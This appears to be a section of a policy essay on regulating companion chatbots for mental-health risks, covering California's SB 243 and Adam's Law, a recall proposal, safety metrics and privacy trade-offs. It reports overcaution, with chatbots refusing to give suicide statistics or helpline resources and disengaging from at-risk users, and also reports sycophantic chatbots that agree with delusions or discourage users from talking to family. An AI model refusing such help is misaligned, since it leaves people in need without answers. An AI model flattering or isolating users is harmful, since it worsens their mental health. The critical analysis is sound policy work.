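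The new limits are much stricter. By default, chatbots will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and will not send them push notifications or draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, or claiming to have feelings. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, operators must assess its risks to children and document what they have done to reduce those risks.

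The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), says that if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the operator must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator need not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. Lecher describes a stricter rule, reporting that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

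The difference between the two accounts also matters for the law's definitions. Operators must assess any reasonably foreseeable physical harm, which should include suicide. But psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable in "a reasonable child". A chatbot that worsened delusions only in children already prone to psychosis, as in scenario B, might therefore pass the assessment unless it also led to physical harm. By contrast, the eggshell-skull rule in injury cases makes defendants liable for the full extent of an injury even if the victim's unusual vulnerability made it worse.

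### Bernstein's recall proposal

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution brief, Bernstein (2026) argues that regulators should treat companion chatbots more like drugs and medical devices. In the United States, software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would instead consider its effects on health. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot operates within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Because many chatbots are already on sale, Bernstein considers recall the most urgent tool. The Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could order a company to withdraw an unsafe chatbot until the company fixed the problem.

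Recalls are less drastic than they sound. Most are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that companies carry them out because they know an agency could force them to. Carmakers already do some recalls through remote software updates, and a chatbot company could do the same. OpenAI did something much like a voluntary recall when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, although no American agency had the power to order one.

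Bernstein's best argument is that if one company makes its chatbot less engaging, it may lose users to companies that don't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. The therapy chatbot Woebot is a partial example. It once operated in more than 120 countries but shut down while seeking FDA approval. Cooper and colleagues attribute the shutdown partly to the FDA not having worked out how to regulate Woebot, and partly to competition from chatbots that never sought approval. A rule for every company would have removed the second problem but not the first.

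Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, since a company could return to the market with a safer product. One such proposal, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), would have kept companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other things, but Newsom vetoed it. No company can guarantee that its model will never write a harmful reply, so a strict reading of the bill might have kept nearly every companion chatbot away from children. In that case, the recall would have been a ban in practice, because companies couldn't have met the standard for returning to the market.

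Approval before launch would work better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose a company had to rule out a fall in socialising of a tenth of a standard deviation. If its chatbot had no effect, the company would need about 1,240 people with the chatbot and 1,240 without it for an 80% chance of passing, which is a reasonable size for a trial. But even a year-long trial with 3,000 people in each group would reveal almost nothing about psychosis. At the invented rates in scenario B, the researchers would expect 0.9 first episodes without the chatbot and 1.2 with it.

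Frequent updates make approval harder still, because the version that passes the trial may not be the one people are using six months later. This is a good reason to emphasize monitoring and recall after launch, as Bernstein does. Recalls have limits too. Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove unsafe apps by foreign companies from their American app stores, but people could still reach those chatbots through a web browser. A developer also cannot remotely repair a model that people have downloaded to their computers.

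The brief also overstates some of the evidence. For instance, it says that some companion bots "induce psychosis in users", which the hospital records from Denmark and Tennessee do not establish. This uncertainty is a reason to require better data from companies, but it makes a compulsory recall harder to justify.

### Identified people and whole groups

California's two laws combine both of Rose's strategies, while Bernstein's proposal relies almost entirely on changing the product.

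| Rule | Measures for people the company has identified | Measures for a whole group |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Crisis referrals for users who express suicidal thoughts | Protocol against suicide content; notice that the chatbot is software; break reminders for known minors |
| Adam's Law | Alert to a parent, or connection to a crisis line, when a child is in imminent danger | Time limits, no long-term memory and less flattery for all children who use the chatbot |
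| Bernstein's proposal | None | Approval before launch; recall of unsafe chatbots |

Age limits fall between the two strategies. They single out a group that may be at higher risk, but they don't require the company to judge anyone's mental health. Within that group, the time limits and the rule on flattery are a population strategy, because they apply to everyone regardless of mental health.

Adam's Law lets an operator choose between determining every user's age and giving everyone the protections meant for children. Under the second option, adults would also have a two-hour daily limit, so companies with many adult customers will probably check ages. Most adults will then keep the more flattering chatbot if the company offers one. Ms. A was 26, so neither the time limit nor the rule on flattery would have protected her.

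### Good replies and safe conversations

The easiest target to measure is the share of test prompts that a chatbot answers well. A developer can run thousands of prompts overnight and compare model versions. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that chatbots often do well on single messages that clearly describe a crisis, but do worse when the signs emerge over many messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares judging a chatbot by its final output to running an alcohol programme only for people who are visibly jaundiced.

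A company can improve its score without making anyone safer by training the model on the test prompts or by making it refuse too much. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. In a study that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Google's Gemini would not say how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Refusing the second question could count as caution on a crude test, but it leaves a person looking for help without a direct answer.

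Keeping whole conversations safe is a better target, but much harder to meet. If every reply independently had a 99% chance of being safe, only 13% of 200-reply conversations would be safe throughout. At 99.9%, 82% would be. Real replies are not independent, because a model that has agreed with a delusion once is probably more likely to do so again. In a 40-turn test that OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version was more stable. Many tests use only about five turns, although harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

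A transcript also leaves out most of what is happening to the user. Two people can type the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say very little. A conversation about science fiction may look harmless but still do damage if the user has stayed up until four in the morning for five nights in a row. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* therefore recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider evidence against those beliefs, and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would also track users' sleep and later behaviour.

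A company could meet a target for the share of conversations that turn unsafe by making conversations shorter. Suppose 5% of long conversations turn unsafe, but only 1% of short ones do. If a length limit makes a user replace one long conversation with ten short ones, the share that turn unsafe falls from 5% to 1%, but the user's expected number of unsafe conversations doubles from 0.05 to 0.1.

The company could also end a conversation as soon as the user mentions suicide. One study described by Saltz and Leibowicz found that an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk. In psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with worse outcomes, and people who call crisis lines often improve during the call. These findings don't prove that a chatbot's refusals harm users, but they are a good reason not to count every refusal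 as a success.

### Harm per user and total harm

Harm per user is measured from people's outcomes instead of from text. A developer would measure the rate of an outcome such as psychiatric admissions among its users, then subtract the rate among comparable people who use another version of the chatbot or none. The difference is an average, so it doesn't show which users are harmed.

A company could lower its rate of harm per user by adding people who hardly use the product. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and it harms 1,000 of them a year, or ten per million. If the company adds the chatbot to a search page and gains another 100 million users who only ask about the weather, the rate falls to five per million, but the chatbot still harms 1,000 people a year. Closing the accounts of everyone who seems unwell would also lower the rate, even if they all moved to a more dangerous chatbot.

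If the rate of harm stays constant, the number of cases grows with the number of users. At scenario A's rate of about 60 extra cases per million users a year, 800 million users would have about 48,000 extra cases, and 900 million would have about 54,000. To keep the total at 48,000, the company would have to lower the rate to about 53 per million. If the rate stayed at 60, the company could truthfully say that its chatbot was no more dangerous than the year before, even though 6,000 more people had become ill. The rate may also change as the product spreads, because later users may be younger, lonelier or less interested in chatbots than the first ones.

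As more people use a chatbot, its benefits grow too. If it helps far more people than it harms, a larger number of cases doesn't by itself show that fewer people should use it. A target for total harm doesn't count these benefits, so a developer could reach a target of zero by switching the chatbot off.

Judging products by total harm can also make a small, dangerous product look acceptable. A companion app with a million users and 600 extra cases a year causes less total harm than a chatbot with 800 million users and 800 extra cases, but each of its users faces 600 times the extra risk. Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its safety audits until 2032. The exemption makes some sense if the aim is to reduce total harm, since the largest chatbots reach the most children, but less if the aim is to protect a child who uses a risky app from a small company.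 According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, the industry group American Innovators Network thought the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

A company's total number of extra cases can fall while the country's total rises. If ten million people leave a chatbot that causes 60 extra cases per million users and move to one that causes 120, the first company has 600 fewer cases and the second has 1,200 more. A regulator would therefore do better to limit each company's rate and track the total across all companies.

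California's laws set no numerical target for any of these four quantities. They mostly require companies to have procedures and follow them, and auditors under Adam's Law will check whether they do. The penalties do increase with the number of children affected. A negligent violation can bring a penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child, which could come to $5 billion for a million children.

### Protecting 60% of vulnerable users or halving the risk for everyone

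In scenario A, the chatbot adds about 60 cases a year per million users, 20 of them among the vulnerable 1%. In scenario B, it adds 100 cases, all in the vulnerable group. The table compares how many extra cases each measure would prevent.

| Measure | Prevented in scenario A | Prevented in scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Fully protect 60% of vulnerable users | 12 | 60 |
| Fully protect 25% of vulnerable users | 5 | 25 |
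| Halve the extra risk for everyone | about 30 | 50 |
| Protect 60% of vulnerable users and halve the extra risk for the rest | about 36 | 80 |

The better strategy depends on how the harm is distributed. Protecting 60% of vulnerable users prevents more cases than halving everyone's extra risk in scenario B, but less than half as many in scenario A. Even perfect protection for the whole vulnerable group would prevent only 20 cases in A.

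The general rule is simple. If a share *s* of the extra cases occurs among vulnerable users and a company fully protects a share *f* of those users, it prevents *f* × *s* of the extra cases. Cutting everyone's extra risk by a share *k* prevents *k*. With *f* at 60% and *k* at 50%, the high-risk strategy prevents more cases only if

*s* > 0.5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 83%

So more than five sixths of the extra harm would have to fall on people the company could in principle recognise as vulnerable, and nobody knows whether that much does.

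Reaching 60% would also be difficult. The company would have to find, for example, 75% of vulnerable users and prevent 80% of the extra cases among them. If it found half of them and prevented half of the extra cases among those it found, it would prevent only 25% of the extra cases in the vulnerable group. Halving everyone's risk would then be better in both scenarios. A search based on past psychosis would also miss first episodes, like most of those at Vanderbilt.

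Changing the product might not halve the risk either. If it cut everyone's extra risk by only a fifth, it would prevent 12 cases in scenario A and 20 in scenario B. But the change might help vulnerable users more than others, just as a lower maximum bet affects heavy gamblers most. If a less flattering chatbot cut vulnerable users' extra risk by 70%, it would prevent 70 cases in scenario B, more than protecting 60% of those users would.

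A developer can use both strategies, and the last row of the table suggests that it should if the costs are acceptable.

### Privacy, stigma and lost benefits

At the rates used earlier for a suicide detector, only about one flag in eight was correct, and even a correct flag rarely identifies someone who is about to die. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every 100 people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that rate applied to the correctly flagged users, about one in 230 of all flagged users would die by suicide in that time. It seems reasonable to show all 230 a helpline number, but not to send the police to all of them.

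Some people avoid helplines because they fear the police or being hospitalized against their will, and they might stop confiding in a chatbot for the same reason. Suppose a detector catches 95% of suicidal users who mention their thoughts. If a third of those users stop mentioning them when they learn that the company may alert someone, the detector will catch only 63% of the original group. A teenager might reasonably stop confiding in a chatbot that can write to their parents. Adam's Law requires the company to tell children about this possibility, which is fair to them but could make them more guarded.

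Labelling people as high-risk can also stigmatise them, especially if they lose access to a product that everyone else can use. An adult with well-controlled bipolar disorder might resent a chatbot that became stiff and cautious because of the diagnosis. Reducing flattery for everyone avoids this problem because the company doesn't need to know who has bipolar disorder.

Age checks affect the privacy of people who were never at risk. Under Adam's Law, apps will usually receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system. This does not work for many people who use a chatbot in a web browser. Eichen and Leong write that California's draft rules would let companies estimate age from a face, check government identification, or use cryptography to confirm that someone is an adult without revealing more. Asking for a date of birth would not be enough. The cryptographic method seems best for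 people who want to discuss their mental health anonymously.

The hardest effect of a recall to measure is the loss of the app's benefits to users. Bernstein's brief cites the Replika survey, in which 3% of students said the chatbot had halted their suicidal thoughts. This is weak evidence, but a recall could do more harm than good even if the true figure were far lower. In scenario B, removing an app with a million users would prevent 100 serious breakdowns a year. If one user in 10,000 had a breakdown because the app was removed, the recall would cause as many breakdowns as it prevented.

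How much people lose depends on what the recall involves. A remote update that stopped an app from encouraging delusions could keep most of the comfort it gives users, while taking the app away would remove all of it. Bernstein acknowledges that some adults in intimate relationships with AI companions have been very distressed when a company changed the companion's personality, and concludes that regulators should act before more people become attached. This is a sensible argument for testing new products early. The same distress is also a reason to give users of existing products notice and make changes gradually, unless the danger is immediate.

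### Drugs, food supplements and warning labels

Regulators already have different rules for products sold for different purposes. The experts whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed compared some chatbots to over-the-counter drugs, which are sold to relieve a particular condition and must be safe and effective. They compared others to food supplements, which are sold only to make generally healthy people feel better. A supplement-like chatbot that does nothing is less of a concern than one that someone uses instead of seeing a psychiatrist, or uses so much that it does harm.

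Neither comparison fits ChatGPT very well. Regulators can accept a drug with a rare fatal side effect because they know what the drug is for and can weigh its benefits against the risk. OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT will treat depression, so there is no specific medical benefit to weigh against the deaths that plaintiffs blame on it. Yet if the plaintiffs are right, its side effects are far worse than what we would accept from a vitamin pill. And no doctor asks about a user's history or checks on them after the first week, as one would with lamotrigine.

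Cooper and colleagues suggest a requirement between these two standards. Designers would have to identify a chatbot's "active ingredient", a proven way it improves well-being, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The experts did not consider a tool responsibly designed if it lacked one. Some compared such tools to social media, whose makers discovered too late that anger was keeping people engaged. This standard is awkward to apply to a general chatbot, because most people use it for something other than their mental health. It would be easier to apply to an app that advertises itself as a source of emotional support.

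The supplement comparison also suggests warning labels, which leave the decision to the user. SB 243 already requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. A digital health professor interviewed by Cooper and colleagues doubted that labels would change much, since people eat potato chips with the nutrition label in front of them. Someone who felt better after talking to ChatGPT yesterday will probably click past a warning today. Warnings are least likely to work on people who are losing touch with reality, because they may not believe the warning applies to them.

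Several clinicians in the study wanted chatbots to assess suicide risk properly and guarantee a referral to care. Similarly, a family doctor must find another treatment or a specialist if the first treatment fails. SB 243 requires much less, since a chatbot can comply by displaying a hotline number. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a phone number is not a safety plan, which a clinician and patient write together to cover warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The direct connection to a crisis line in Adam's Law is closer to what the clinicians wanted.

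### Adverse-event reports

Drug companies must report suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale. Bernstein wants chatbot companies to have a similar duty to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as in the hours people spend with a companion. Bernstein also asks whether schools should report, since a school may notice effects of an AI tutor that the tutor's maker cannot see. Bernstein responds to complaints about the burden by pointing out that companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes.

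Reports of side effects are most informative when the illness is very rare without the product. The skin reaction that lamotrigine can cause is so rare otherwise that fairly few reports can reveal a problem. Psychosis and suicide are much more common. About 1,400 suicides a week are expected among ChatGPT's users, so a regulator could receive hundreds of accurate reports without learning whether ChatGPT had caused any of the deaths. The reports could still reveal a recurring fault, such as a chatbot that keeps telling users not to talk to their families.

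Under Adam's Law, operators must let outsiders report risks to children, and the attorney general must set up a public complaints system by January 1, 2028. The law does not appear to require operators to publish how many reports they receive. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes a system more useful for research, in which clinicians would report suspected cases, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to later hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

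Linking transcripts to medical records creates privacy risks. The paper recommends removing names, keeping identifying details separate and limiting who can see the data. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a March 2026 workshop where participants from AI companies, mental health organisations and elsewhere discussed having a trusted third party store sensitive conversations for researchers, so that no single company controlled them.

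A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for harm. If one company searches its conversations carefully and finds 500 serious cases, while a similar company barely looks and finds 50, a regulator that punished high counts would punish the more careful company. A better system would have outside auditors search a random sample of each company's conversations in the same way, and would penalise companies for hiding cases rather than for finding them.

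To decide on a recall, a regulator would still need a comparison group. It could require companies to stagger major updates by region, and agree in advance on how large a rise in emergency visits would trigger a recall. The regulator could then withdraw a dangerous update without proving which visits the update had caused.
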